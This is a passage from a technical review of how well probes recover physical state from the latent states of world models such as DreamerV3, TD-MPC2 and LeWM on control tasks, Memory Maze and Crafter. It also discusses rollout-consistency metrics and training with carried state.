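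The shuffled control is a weak opponent, though, and the study has no untrained DreamerV3 for comparison. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* shows how much that can matter. Its author, Richard Bao, searched the deterministic state *h* of DreamerV3 models for a quantity that stays nearly constant within each video of a swinging pendulum but differs between videos. The physical quantity with this property is energy,

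$$
E=\tfrac{1}{6}\dot\theta^{2}+5\cos\theta ,
$$

which depends on the angular velocity $\dot\theta$ as well as the angle. In three trained models, the quantity he found had a correlation with energy of 0.967 to 0.975. In six models with random weights, the same search gave correlations from 0.17 up to 0.908. A recurrent network that has learned nothing can thus preserve a good deal of information about motion, simply because traces of earlier frames remain in its memory. Training made the result reliable from one model to the next, and raised the best value only a little.

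So for DreamerV3 on CartPole, we can't tell how much of the fall from 100% to 9.5% is due to learning. Comparing image and state input avoids this problem because both kinds of model trained for the same task. However, the state-input models receive velocities directly and could do little more than copy them into the latent state.

### Linear probes and agreement between runs

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also fitted linear probes, using ordinary least squares. They trained the probes on 80% of the episodes, which gave them 80,000 latent states with 1,536 coordinates each, so overfitting shouldn't be much of a problem even without a ridge penalty. A more serious concern is that the latent states may not encode physical variables linearly, since nothing in DreamerV3's loss favours a linear encoding.

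*world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, gives some indication of how arbitrary the latent coordinates are. It fitted a linear map from the latent states of one model to those of another trained from a different seed. The map explained only 43.4% of the variance for DreamerV3, against 87.5% for TD-MPC2. Part of the disagreement may be unrelated to physics, since DreamerV3's latent state also encodes whatever the decoder needs to reconstruct the image. In practice, a probe fitted to one DreamerV3 model is of little use for another, even if both have the same design and training task.

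Schmidt and colleagues don't expect linear recovery from their own model on these tasks either. The theory behind it guarantees linear recovery only if the true state varies randomly in every direction, and these simulators have no noise. When the researchers added increasing noise to the dynamics of 71 chaotic systems, the median R² of a linear read-out rose from about 0.8 to 0.98. A poor linear score on a noiseless simulator may therefore come from the training data.

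### Two conditions for a faithful model

A probe measures the latent state at one moment. To include what happens between moments, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define a faithful world model. Write $f$ for the simulator's transition from one state to the next, $\hat f$ for the model's transition between latent states, and $r$ for the map from a simulator state $s$ to the latent state the encoder assigns to it. The model is faithful if it satisfies two conditions:

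$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{dynamics equivariance:}\quad & \hat f(r(s),a)=r(f(s,a)) \quad \text{for all states } s \text{ and actions } a,\\
\text{state sufficiency:}\quad & r(s)=r(s') \text{ only if } s=s'.
\end{aligned}
$$

Dynamics equivariance means that predicting in the latent space and then waiting for the simulator gives the same result as letting the simulator move first and encoding what it did. If this holds for one step, it holds for any number, because the output of each step is again the correct encoding of a simulator state:

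$$
\hat f\big(\hat f(r(s),a),a'\big)=\hat f\big(r(f(s,a)),a'\big)=r\big(f(f(s,a),a')\big).
$$

State sufficiency means that the encoder maps different simulator states to different latent states, so no physical information is lost. An encoder that mapped every state to the same vector would trivially satisfy equivariance but not state sufficiency.

The definition fits a recurrent model only approximately. DreamerV3's *h* depends on the whole history, so two histories that end in the same physical state can give different values of *h*. In that case $r$ is not strictly a function of the simulator state.

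Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures equivariance. For each test episode $e$, the model starts from an encoded observation and predicts $H$ steps ahead using the recorded actions. The score compares this prediction $\hat z_{e,H}$ with the latent state $z_{e,H}$ that the same model infers when it receives the real observations up to that step:

$$
\mathrm{LRC}(H)=1-\frac{\sum_e \|z_{e,H}-\hat z_{e,H}\|^2}{\sum_e \|z_{e,H}-\bar z_H\|^2}.
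$$

Here $z$ is the whole latent state, including *h*, and $\bar z_H$ is its mean over episodes. This is an R² that gives more weight to coordinates that vary more. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon.

Since DreamerV3 samples its stochastic state, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran 500 imagined rollouts from each start and averaged them. If a coordinate has remaining variance $V$, a single well-calibrated random rollout has an expected squared error of $2V$, because both the true value and the sample vary around the mean. Averaging many rollouts brings the error close to $V$ by removing most of the error that sampling adds.

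A high LRC doesn't guarantee that the latent state is complete. On CartPole, one of the world2vec models predicted its own latent states well, with an LRC of 88.9% after one second, but a probe on those states could explain only 38.9% of the variance in the simulator state.

Physical rollout consistency (PRC) does the comparison in the simulator's variables. It applies the frozen nonlinear probes $p_j$ to the predicted latent states and averages the R² over the $d$ variables:

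$$
\mathrm{PRC}(H)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}R^2\big(s_H^{(j)},\,p_j(\hat z_H)\big).
$$

PRC means the same for every model, whatever its latent space looks like, but it needs the simulator's records and trustworthy probes.

### Accurate probes with wrong dynamics

The two synthetic failures described earlier fit this scheme. Noisy transitions left probe scores at R² = 1 because a probe on encoded states tests $r$, not $\hat f$. Suppose a latent state contains exactly the position and velocity of a cart, but the learned transition moves the cart 10% too far at each step. At two metres per second, the true cart covers 1.2 metres in 30 steps and the imagined one covers 1.32 metres, yet every probe on encoded states would still be perfect. The invertible mixing ruined linear scores, but it satisfies state sufficiency by definition, so the failure lies in the linear probe.

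In another synthetic case, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider left the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder instead. Decoding stayed good and the reward could stay high, but LRC at 30 steps collapsed.

The physics of a pole near the upright position makes this less surprising. For a uniform rod of length $L$ on a fixed pivot, initial errors in angle and angular velocity, $\delta\theta_0$ and $\delta\omega_0$, grow as

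$$
\delta\theta(t)=\delta\theta_0\cosh(kt)+\frac{\delta\omega_0}{k}\sinh(kt),\qquad k=\sqrt{\frac{3g}{2L}} .
$$

With a length of one metre, $k$ is about 3.8 per second. Over 30 CartPole steps, or 0.6 seconds, an initial error of 1° in the angle grows to 5°, and an initial error of 10° per second in the angular velocity produces an angle error of about 13°. Velocity errors that look small in a table of probe scores can therefore spoil a forecast even if the model's physics is perfect.

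The planner in the synthetic cases worked despite noisy encodings because it replanned at every decision. Each time, it tried 50 random action sequences in its model, executed only the first action of the best one, and then encoded the state again. The large errors at the end of an imagined sequence therefore never accumulated in the real episode.

### How far DreamerV3's forecasts hold

With state input, DreamerV3's LRC on CartPole was 95.2% after 10 steps (a fifth of a second) and 81.9% after 30. With image input, it was only 63.8% after 10 steps. For all three kinds of model, rollouts from images deteriorated faster than rollouts from states, and their scores approached that of a baseline that predicts no movement. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider decoded example rollouts with their probes, the pole angle predicted by each image-based model diverged from the true angle within 30 steps.

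Prediction errors were largest at high speeds. The median velocity error was 2 to 15 times larger with image input, depending on the model and on whether the velocity was for the cart or the pole.

The test design puts the image-based DreamerV3 at a disadvantage. According to the paper, each rollout starts from the encoded first observation of an episode, so DreamerV3 has seen only one image and has no earlier ones from which to infer velocity, while TD-MPC2 and LeWM take three frames at a time. The disadvantage is limited because the test episodes start with velocities near zero. Still, providing about a second of real images before each rollout would have tested the recurrent memory more fairly and been closer to how the agent normally works.

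Schmidt and colleagues report an average LRC of 52.3% across the three tasks for image-based DreamerV3 one second ahead. Forecasts were better on Reacher, where the arm stays still unless a motor moves it, than on Pendulum and CartPole, where gravity keeps acting. The researchers also compared each predicted latent state with the correct future observation and 512 others. The correct one was closest 52.7% of the time, compared with about 0.2% by chance. So although the forecasts are inaccurate, they still contain a lot of information about the particular episode.

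In Bao's pendulum study, the energy-like quantity stayed almost constant while DreamerV3 received real frames but drifted during imagined rollouts, which points to a fault in the model's transition. Bao therefore corrected *h* after every imagined step to move the quantity back towards its starting value. Over 50 steps, this lowered image prediction error by 2.9% to 3.5% in the three models. Corrections based on random quantities raised the error by a median of 53.9%, although in one model several of them worked better than the energy-like correction.

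Bao concludes that DreamerV3 learned a physical constraint from video but that its imagined rollouts violate that constraint. The direction of the effect supports this conclusion, but its size suggests that energy drift accounts for only a small part of the error. He trained his models for at most 30 minutes, without actions, so a fully trained agent might behave differently.

### High rewards despite inaccurate rollouts

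Schmidt and colleagues report that the image-based DreamerV3 agents earned rewards of 899 on CartPole, 792 on Reacher and 668 on Pendulum, out of a maximum of 1,000. From these figures alone, a reader would assume that the CartPole model was excellent.

DreamerV3 doesn't need accurate long forecasts at run time. Its policy picks each action from a latent state that includes the newest image, so errors in imagined rollouts matter only through the short rollouts it trains on. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest two further explanations. Training on rewards may allow shortcuts that work for one task without modelling the whole system, or the policy and value networks may contain predictive information that makes up for the faults of the transition model. (A value network estimates the reward still to come beyond the end of a short rollout.)

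They tested something close to the second explanation on TD-MPC2, which normally plans only three steps ahead and uses its value network to estimate the return beyond that. They removed the reward and value networks and had a planner search the model's latent transitions for actions that would bring the decoded body to a goal. On Pendulum and CartPole, planning up to 10 steps ahead gave almost random results. With horizons of 20 to 50 steps, the state-input model recovered its usual reward of about 900, but the image-based one reached only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. The value network had evidently been compensating for poor long forecasts. The same may be true of DreamerV3, which also trains with a value network, but nobody has run this test on it.

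Conversely, the best world2vec model on CartPole from images had an LRC of 97.7% after one second but earned a reward of only 232. It plans towards an image of the goal without having learned from rewards, so the comparison with DreamerV3 reflects differences in both the model and the controller. Even so, LRC and reward need to be measured separately.

### Supplying the true velocity

If poor velocity estimates cause the bad forecasts, giving the models exact velocities should fix the forecasts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new CartPole models whose encoders received the true velocities of the cart and pole along with the images. During imagined rollouts, the models received no further images or velocities. The table compares the results, with LRC measured after 10 steps.

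| | State input | Images | Images and true velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3: velocity error | 2.3% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| DreamerV3: LRC | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2: velocity error | 1.2% | 11.5% | 1.9% |
| TD-MPC2: LRC | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWM: velocity error | 0.7% | 10.2% | 1.3% |
| LeWM: LRC | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The intervention worked well for TD-MPC2's forecasts and slightly improved LeWM's, which were already good at this distance. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write that it had no effect on DreamerV3, but the results look worse than that, since LRC fell by 26 points and the agent's reward also fell.

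They suggest that the problem arises because the RSSM's posterior receives the true velocity but its prior doesn't. This could create a mismatch between the latent states inferred from observations and those the model imagines.

That may be part of the reason, but the problem seems to start earlier. The velocity error hardly changed, so most of the new information never reached the latent state in a form the probe could read. DreamerV3's loss does little to make the posterior encode velocity, because the decoder didn't have to reproduce it in this experiment and the KL term penalizes detail that the prior doesn't predict. TD-MPC2 and LeWM instead train their transitions to predict the encoder's next output, including velocity. If this explanation is right, giving DreamerV3 a prediction head for velocity would help more than giving it velocity as an input. The experiment doesn't show what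 DreamerV3 would do with accurate velocities, because its latent state never contained them.

### The same information in harder coordinates

Even with true velocities, TD-MPC2's forecasts from images didn't match those from states. Unlike states, images are also a complicated nonlinear function of the positions. To isolate the effect of this nonlinearity, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the CartPole images with the five state variables, passed through a fixed invertible mixing of zero to three layers.

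They trained all three kinds of model this way and based their discussion on LeWM because its loss comes closest to the equivariance condition. LeWM's reward and LRC fell together as the mixing got deeper. The controller solved the task with one layer, where the position error was about 0.5%, but failed with two, where the error exceeded 1.5%. It also failed with the image-based LeWM, which had an error slightly over 1%.

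So the successful and failed cases differed by one percentage point in probe error, even though all these errors would be excellent by the usual standards of probing. LeWM's controller depends entirely on imagined rollouts, in which small errors grow. DreamerV3's policy tolerates small errors better, but anyone reading its forecasts has to contend with the same growth of errors as in LeWM's planning.

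Longer forecasts during training seem to help with both problems. Schmidt and colleagues train world2vec on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps, an idea close to PlaNet's latent overshooting. In one version of the model, going from 1 to 20 training steps raised LRC after one second from 59% to 90% on Pendulum and from 0% to 86% on CartPole. In another version, the same change raised the R² of a probe on the encoded state from 0.70 to 0.95 on Reacher and from 0.64 to 0.87 on CartPole. World2vec is a much smaller model without an image decoder or a recurrent memory, so these gains might not carry over to an RSSM.

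### Probes on imagined states

PRC depends on probes trained only on latent states inferred from real observations. Imagined latent states can drift into regions where the probe has no training data, and its output there may be wrong even if the forecast is right. The probe can also turn a meaningless vector into a plausible pole angle, which makes a bad forecast look reasonable. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider acknowledge that PRC may partly reflect probe errors at longer horizons.

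Averaging over 500 rollouts probably makes this worse for DreamerV3. If the pole tips left in half of the rollouts and right in the other half, the averaged class probabilities describe neither outcome, and no real image would have produced them. The average is still a sensible prediction for LRC, but it is an odd input for a nonlinear probe.

A probe trained on imagined states, with the simulator's values at the same step as targets, would learn to correct the model's regular mistakes. If imagined carts always lagged five centimetres behind real ones, the probe would add five centimetres to every reading, and the forecast would look more accurate than it was. Such a probe measures how much information about the future survives in the rollout. Testing whether imagined states represent the simulator's values in the same way as encoded states requires a probe trained on encoded states and applied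 unchanged to imagined ones.

LRC does not use probes, but it gives weight to latent coordinates that may have no physical meaning. LRC and PRC mostly agree. Over horizons of 1 to 30 steps, their correlation across models, inputs and tasks was 0.81, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. Most image-based models scored higher on PRC than on LRC, so LRC alone makes their physical forecasts look somewhat worse than they are. Some agents earned high reward even though their rollouts were inaccurate under both measures.

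### The agents' own trajectories and larger bodies

The poor forecasts might have come from unfamiliar situations, because random actions lead to states that a trained agent rarely visits. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore collected new episodes with each model's own controller. LRC stayed the same or fell in every case except image-based LeWM on Reacher, and DreamerV3 still earned high rewards with a low LRC.

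This rules out the explanation that DreamerV3 is accurate on the states its own policy visits and fails only elsewhere. But the forecasts may not have been less accurate in centimetres or degrees. A skilled controller's episodes vary less, which lowers any score based on R² even if the errors stay the same size. Measuring the errors on these episodes in physical units would show whether the forecasts were worse.

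All three tasks are deterministic and have at most six state variables, and the only hidden information is what a single frame doesn't show. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present them as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model. Three tasks are enough for that purpose, but too few to estimate how common the failure is. The one larger test in the study used a TD-MPC2 model trained jointly on 30 control tasks, with states as input. Reward and LRC at 30 steps were uncorrelated across these tasks (−0.11), and LRC tended to be lower for bodies with more state variables (−0.53). On most of the walker tasks, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero.

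## Memory Maze: walls and objects that are out of view

A model can recover a pole's velocity from the last few frames, but predicting what is behind a wall may require an image from two minutes ago. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced Memory Maze, a set of random 3D mazes that test this kind of memory, and used probes to measure how much of each maze DreamerV2's RSSM retains. In small mazes, the probes recovered most of the layout. In large mazes, they predicted walls barely better than a fixed guess, although the latent state still contained rough information about where the objects were.

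### The mazes, the recordings and the probe

The agent sees the maze through first-person images of 64 by 64 pixels. The colour of the image's border shows which object to find next. Touching that object earns a reward of 1 and changes the colour. Each episode has a new maze, but its walls and objects stay in place throughout the episode, so an agent that remembers them can take the shortest path to an object instead of searching again. The smallest mazes are 9 by 9 cells with three objects, and the largest are 15 by 15 with six objects in nine rooms.

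For the probing experiments, Pasukonis and colleagues recorded 30,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps (about four minutes) in each of these two sizes, and kept 1,000 of them for testing. A scripted planner walked to random points with some noise in its actions, so the recordings cover the mazes more evenly than a trained agent's would. The world models were trained on these recordings for a million gradient steps. They had the same design as the DreamerV2 agents that played the game, with 2,048 units in *h* instead of the usual 600, but they were separate models, so the probe scores and game scores on this benchmark come from different networks.

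One probe predicts whether each cell of the maze contains a wall, and its score is the percentage of cells it gets right. Another predicts where each object is relative to the agent, and its score is the mean squared error. Both scores cover only the second half of each trajectory, because early on the agent has not seen enough of the maze for accurate predictions to be possible. Pasukonis and colleagues intended that a perfect memory could reach 100% accuracy and zero error. However, 500 steps may not always be enough to see all nine rooms of a large maze, so the true ceiling there may be somewhat lower.

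The probe has four hidden layers of 1,024 units. Besides *h* and *z*, it receives the agent's true position and orientation, because the wall map uses a fixed grid and the images don't reveal where on that grid the agent started. If the latent state encodes a wall two cells ahead and an opening on the left, the probe can use the true position and orientation to put both in the right place on the map. A model could therefore get a good wall score without recording where the agent is in the maze.

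### Scores and controls

Raw accuracy is misleading here because many cells are the same in almost every maze. A constant guess, which gives the same answer for every maze, already gets 80.8% of the cells right in small mazes. To show how much of the possible gain each model makes, the scores can be rescaled so that the constant guess gets 0 and a perfect prediction gets 1:

$$
g_{\text{walls}}=\frac{A-A_{\text{const}}}{100\%-A_{\text{const}}},\qquad
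g_{\text{objects}}=1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{const}}}.
$$

The object version is an ordinary R², apart from small differences between training and test data. The table shows the rescaled value in brackets after each score.

| | Walls 9×9 | Walls 15×15 | Object error 9×9 | Object error 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 80.8% (0) | 78.3% (0) | 23.9 (0) | 64.8 (0) |
| Memoryless encoder | 84.1% (0.17) | 78.7% (0.02) | 17.2 (0.28) | 56.2 (0.13) |
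| RSSM | 89.0% (0.43) | 80.0% (0.08) | 8.3 (0.65) | 39.5 (0.39) |
| Separate encoder and recurrent network, carried state | 90.0% (0.48) | 80.2% (0.09) | 7.8 (0.67) | 34.9 (0.46) |
| RSSM, carried state | 94.0% (0.69) | 80.5% (0.10) | 6.2 (0.74) | 33.8 (0.48) |
| Supervised oracle | 99.7% (0.98) | 88.5% (0.47) | 0.3 (0.99) | 9.2 (0.86) |

The memoryless encoder's score shows how much the current frame alone reveals. The supervised oracle has the same architecture as the separate encoder and recurrent network, but the probe's error trains the whole model. "Carried state" refers to a training method explained below.

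In a small maze of 81 cells, the constant guess gets about 16 cells wrong and the memoryless encoder gets 13 wrong. The RSSM with carried state gets about five wrong, roughly 60% fewer than the memoryless encoder. This is strong evidence that the latent state contains information about walls the agent can no longer see. Memorised layouts can't explain the result, because the test mazes are new to both the model and the probe.

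In a large maze of 225 cells, the same model gets about 44 cells wrong, compared with 49 for the constant guess and 48 for the memoryless encoder. The probe can recover almost nothing about the walls from what the model has learned. Even the supervised oracle achieves less than half of the possible improvement, so the large maze is hard for this kind of network whatever loss it is trained with.

The results are different for objects. In large mazes, the RSSM with carried state has an error of 33.8, far below the memoryless encoder's 56.2. Two random points in a square with sides of length $L$ have a mean squared distance of $L^2/3$, which is 27 for the small maze and 75 for the large one. The constant guess has errors close to these values, so the unit is evidently squared cells. Taking square roots of the errors shows that the RSSM with carried state is typically off by 2.5 cells in small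 mazes, about the width of a small room, and by 5.8 cells in large ones, compared with 4.9 and 8.0 cells for the constant guess.

Part of the difference between walls and objects probably comes from the scoring. Even a vague memory of an object's direction lowers the squared error used to score objects, but walls are scored on yes-or-no predictions, which a vague memory may not change. If a cell contains a wall in 30% of mazes and the latent state raises the probe's estimate to 45%, the probe still predicts "no wall" and its score doesn't change. The nearly flat wall scores in large mazes show that the model doesn't hold a usable map, but they don't rule out weaker traces of one. The probe's training loss, which depends on the probabilities, would have been a more sensitive score.

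The true position supplied to the probe may also have improved the object scores. A probe given only the agent's position and orientation could always guess the middle of the maze. If agent and objects are spread similarly, this would halve the constant guess's error, to about 32 in large mazes, slightly better than the RSSM's 33.8. But the memoryless encoder would have had the same advantage, and its error was 56.2, so the object probe either didn't receive the position or made little use of it. A control with the position alone would have shown how much it could contribute. If the probe didn't use the position, the object scores are a better test of navigation than the wall scores, because the latent state has to update each object's direction and distance as the agent moves.

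Pasukonis and colleagues probed *h* and *z* only together. But $z_t$ depends only on $h_t$ and the current image, so any information in the latent state about places out of view must be in $h_t$, unless it can be inferred from the image.

### Training with carried state

DreamerV2 trains on short sequences, here 48 steps (12 seconds) long. It sets the recurrent network's initial state to zero for each sequence, even if the sequence comes from the middle of an episode, so during training the model never has a memory more than 48 steps old. At test time, it runs through all 1,000 steps of an episode without a reset.

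Pasukonis and colleagues instead replayed each trajectory in order and started every sequence with the final latent state of the one before:

$$
(h_0,z_0)^{(k+1)}=\mathrm{sg}\big((h_{48},z_{48})^{(k)}\big),
$$

where $k$ numbers the sequences and sg again blocks the gradient. This is truncated backpropagation through time with carried state. The state passes from one sequence to the next, but the gradient stops at the boundary, which keeps the cost of training the same. Each batch contains sequences from 32 different episodes, so that its examples aren't too similar.

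Suppose the agent sees a red ball at step 10 and returns to it at step 300. With a blank start, the training sequence that contains step 300 begins at about step 288, so the latent state has no information about the ball, and the model learns to treat the ball's return as unpredictable. With carried state, *h* may still contain information about the ball. If so, the image at step 300 is easier to predict, and the gradient strengthens the weights that preserve and use that information.

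But no gradient runs from step 300 back to step 10, so the model never directly learns to store information about the ball for that long. It can learn to store information that is often useful within 48 steps, for instance when the agent turns away and back, and then learn in later sequences to keep what is already stored. Having to learn this indirectly may be one reason the method worked less well in large mazes, where the agent is away from each room for longer.

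Other recurrent agents face the same problem. *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) explains that blank initial states may be good enough for Atari games, where the screen shows nearly everything, but prevent a network from learning long-term dependencies in tasks that need memory. A common partial remedy, studied in *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance* (2026), is a burn-in phase, in which the network processes the first steps of each sequence without counting them towards the loss. Burn-in removes the disturbance caused by an unnatural initial state, but it can't restore information about a ball that the agent saw several minutes earlier.

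Training with carried state improved the RSSM on all four probe tests, and raised the rescaled wall score in small mazes from 0.43 to 0.69. The simpler model with a separate encoder, which also trained with carried state, beat the ordinary RSSM on all four tests. On this benchmark, the training method seems to matter at least as much as the architecture. Pasukonis and colleagues credit the RSSM's stochastic state for its remaining lead over the simpler model. That is possible, but the two models also differ in their losses and in whether the encoder and memory are trained together.

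### The case for a four-layer probe

Pasukonis and colleagues rejected a linear probe because it couldn't extract the walls. On the small mazes, accuracy rose as they added layers to the probe, up to four, and further layers added little. They also trained the four-layer probe on an RSSM with random weights, and it did only slightly better than the constant guess. They take the two results as evidence that the probe reads what the model has stored and doesn't produce the map by itself.

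The linear probe's failure says little about how the latent state encodes walls. For the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, a linear probe computes

$$
\hat m_{ij}=w_{ij}^\top x_t+v_{ij}^\top p_t+b_{ij},
$$

where $x_t$ is the latent state and $p_t$ the agent's position and orientation. The two are simply added. But a wall two cells ahead of the agent belongs in a different cell of the map for every position and orientation, so the probe has to combine $x_t$ and $p_t$ in a way that addition can't. Even if the latent state held a perfect map centred on the agent, with one coordinate per cell, this probe would fail. A linear probe for walls relative to the agent would be a fairer test. The object positions are already relative to the agent, but the layer comparison covers only walls.

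The levelling-off of accuracy at four layers is some evidence that the latent state holds a map, but it doesn't settle the question. No probe, however deep, can recover information that isn't in its input, but the latent state might hold something like a list of recent views and movements, from which the probe assembles the map. Accuracy would then also level off once the probe was deep enough to do the assembly.

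The untrained RSSM is a more useful control because it shows that the four-layer probe can't decode a map from arbitrary recurrent activity. The probe also received the true position as an input, so its low score on the untrained RSSM shows that position alone reveals little about the walls.

However, the untrained RSSM also did worse than the memoryless encoder, which had learned to extract visible walls from an image. The untrained RSSM's low score may reflect poor image features as much as poor memory. Testing a trained encoder with a random recurrent network would separate these two causes. The existing checks support the claim that training put the wall information into the latent state, but they don't show that the model itself had assembled this information into a map.

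### Using the probe's error to train the model

In another experiment, Pasukonis and colleagues let the object probe's error train the world model, which turns the probe into a prediction head. They used DreamerV2 agents that played the game for 100 million steps, and averaged the results over five agents per maze size. The agents needed the true object positions only during training. When they played, they had the same images and latent state size as before. The table gives the return, which is the number of objects found per episode.

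| | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path with full knowledge | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human player | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| DreamerV2 | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| DreamerV2, carried state | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| DreamerV2, carried state and probe loss | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

In the 11 by 11 mazes, the probe loss raised the return from 31.4 to 44.5, matching the one human player, who played ten episodes of each maze size. In the 13 by 13 mazes, it raised the return by about three quarters. Evidently, the latent state was already large enough to support much better play, but the standard loss had not made the model use that capacity.

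This is probably because remembering an object does little to lower the standard loss. It helps only when the object comes back into view, because afterwards the image shows it. If a good memory lowers the loss by 5 nats at that step and the object reappears every 100 steps, the average reduction is 0.05 nats per step. The model can often lower the loss more by predicting the texture of the nearest wall. The probe loss penalises a forgotten object at every step, whether or not it is visible.

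Pasukonis and colleagues conclude that memory limits the agents' performance. I/O format could also explain the result, because an object's direction and distance are almost exactly what the policy needs, and the probe loss may have made them easier to read as well as longer-lasting. The comparison can't separate these two effects because it gives returns without probe scores for the same agents. Applying the loss only while an object is in view would separate them, since it would improve the format without training the agents to remember.

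In the largest mazes, Dreamer's return with the probe loss was still far below the human's, and also below the 17.7 of IMPALA, an agent without a world model. The loss covered object positions but not walls, and an object's position isn't enough to find a route to it. Pasukonis and colleagues suggest that IMPALA does better because it learns to remember only what matters for reward, while Dreamer's world model is trained to remember everything. The gain from the probe loss is consistent with this explanation, but IMPALA and Dreamer differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

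Later work has made the method more general. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023), in *Informed POMDP*, trained Dreamer's world model to predict any extra information available only during training, and the agents learned faster in several environments. Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues (2026), in *Reinformed Dreamer*, then pointed out that the encoder receives only the observation, so it can't put the extra information into *z* if the observation doesn't contain it. They added a second encoder that receives the extra information during training, and trained the ordinary encoder to match it through the prior. The new agent matched or beat both DreamerV3 and the earlier version in all but four environments, and took about 20% longer to train. In one group of tasks, the agent observed only the velocities of a body's joints, and the extra information was their positions. The tests did not include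 Memory Maze.

### Later probe scores

In *Facing Off World Model Backbones*, Deng, Park and Ahn (2023) repeated the probing benchmark with an RSSM based on DreamerV3, also with carried state. Its probes did slightly better than those for DreamerV2's RSSM, predicting 95.0% of walls correctly in small mazes and 81.7% in large ones. The object errors were 5.4 and 32.6, respectively.

They also replaced the RSSM's recurrent network with two types of state-space layer, S4 and S5, which update their memory by a linear rule and are better suited to long sequences. In small mazes, S4 gave a wall score of 88.4%, worse than the RSSM's. S5 gave a much better score of 98.3% and reduced the object error to 1.8. In large mazes, S5 reduced the object error to 25.3 but raised the wall score only to 81.8%.

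The comparison between S4 and S5 is hard to interpret because the probes also read different vectors. A state-space layer has a hidden state, which it carries from step to step, and an output, which it passes to the rest of the network. The probe read S4's output but S5's hidden state, which in S4 would have been about 64 times larger. Deng and colleagues suspect that the output mainly describes the current moment while the hidden state holds the long-term memory. This ambiguity doesn't arise in an ordinary RSSM, because *h* is both the hidden state and the output. For other designs, a low probe score may only mean that the probe read the wrong vector.

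Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, found a similar effect on the policy. Their agent, R2I, is DreamerV3 with state-space layers in place of the recurrent network. In memory tasks, learning could fail when the policy received only the layers' output, but worked when the policy received the hidden state.

### Later returns

Samsami and colleagues reported that R2I beat the human player in all but the largest mazes after 400 million steps. In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) trained R2I again, along with DreamerV3, then let both agents keep learning during test episodes. Each agent started every test episode from its original weights and trained on a mixture of old data and what it had seen of the current maze.

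| | Training steps | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, carried state | 100 million | 32.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| DreamerV3, learning during the episode | 100 million | 32.5 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 7.9 |
| R2I | 400 million | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I, learning during the episode | 400 million | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |

DreamerV3's returns are almost the same as DreamerV2's, which is consistent with their similar probe scores. R2I had four times as much training here, but after only 100 million steps it had already reached 45.9 in the 13 by 13 mazes, twice DreamerV3's return. None of these agents trained on true object positions, so a better memory architecture can achieve the same result as the probe loss without using simulator records.

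Learning during the episode stores part of the maze in the network's weights. This makes the simulator state harder to probe, because two agents with the same latent state may make different predictions. A probe trained before the episode may also stop working as the weights change. To check that the gain came from the current maze, Burchi and colleagues gave the agents the same amount of extra training on old data alone. In a simplified 2D version of the largest maze, this left DreamerV3's return at about 47, while training that included the current maze raised it to 185.

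They also compared predicted and real images over clips of 64 frames from the largest 3D mazes. DreamerV3's predictions were closer to the real images than R2I's, although R2I's return was seven times as high. The clips may not be equally difficult, since images are easier to predict when the agent stays in one room. Still, good image predictions over 64 frames evidently don't require the kind of memory an agent needs to find objects.

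None of the probes above tested imagined rollouts. Burchi and colleagues show one example in which DreamerV3 imagines returning to its starting point, but the predicted view no longer matches what was there. In *Perception into Imagination*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured a related failure with a small DreamerV3 agent in 9 by 9 mazes. A separate tracker recorded the positions of objects the agent had seen and supplied them to the encoder, so the world model didn't have to remember them. Li and colleagues ran imagined rollouts of 15 steps along recorded paths to the target and scored how strongly the predicted reward rose on arrival.

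The score was 0.48 when the target was visible at the start, but only 0.15 when it was out of view but in the tracker's memory, even though the policy also received the target's position, updated after every imagined step. Giving the reward head this updated position as well raised the two scores to 0.68 and 0.59. So even with the position among its inputs, the latent state alone gave the reward head little information about whether the agent was about to reach an object it had not seen since the rollout began. These agents trained for only a million steps, a hundredth of the usual amount, and a longer-trained DreamerV3 might do better.

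## Crafter: the player's coordinates and the time elapsed

In Memory Maze, the wall probe received the agent's true position as an input. In *Investigating the Understanding of Spatio-temporal Information in World Models*, Nonaka, Imadate and Ogawa instead tried to recover the player's position and the time elapsed from the latent states of DreamerV3 agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. They gave the deterministic state *h* and the stochastic state *z* to separate probes, whereas the probes in Memory Maze and on DeepMind Control took both as input.

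For position, the probes reached an R² of about 0.22 to 0.24 from *z* and about 0 from *h*. For time, they scored about 0 from both. Passing single frames through the model without the preceding frames would produce the same scores, and the researchers seem to have done something like this. The position score from *h* therefore may not mean that DreamerV3's recurrent memory lacks information about where the player is.

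### Design and scores

Nonaka and colleagues wrote the paper for a University of Tokyo course on world models. They took their method from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which used linear probes to recover the latitude and longitude of well-known places from the language model Llama-2.

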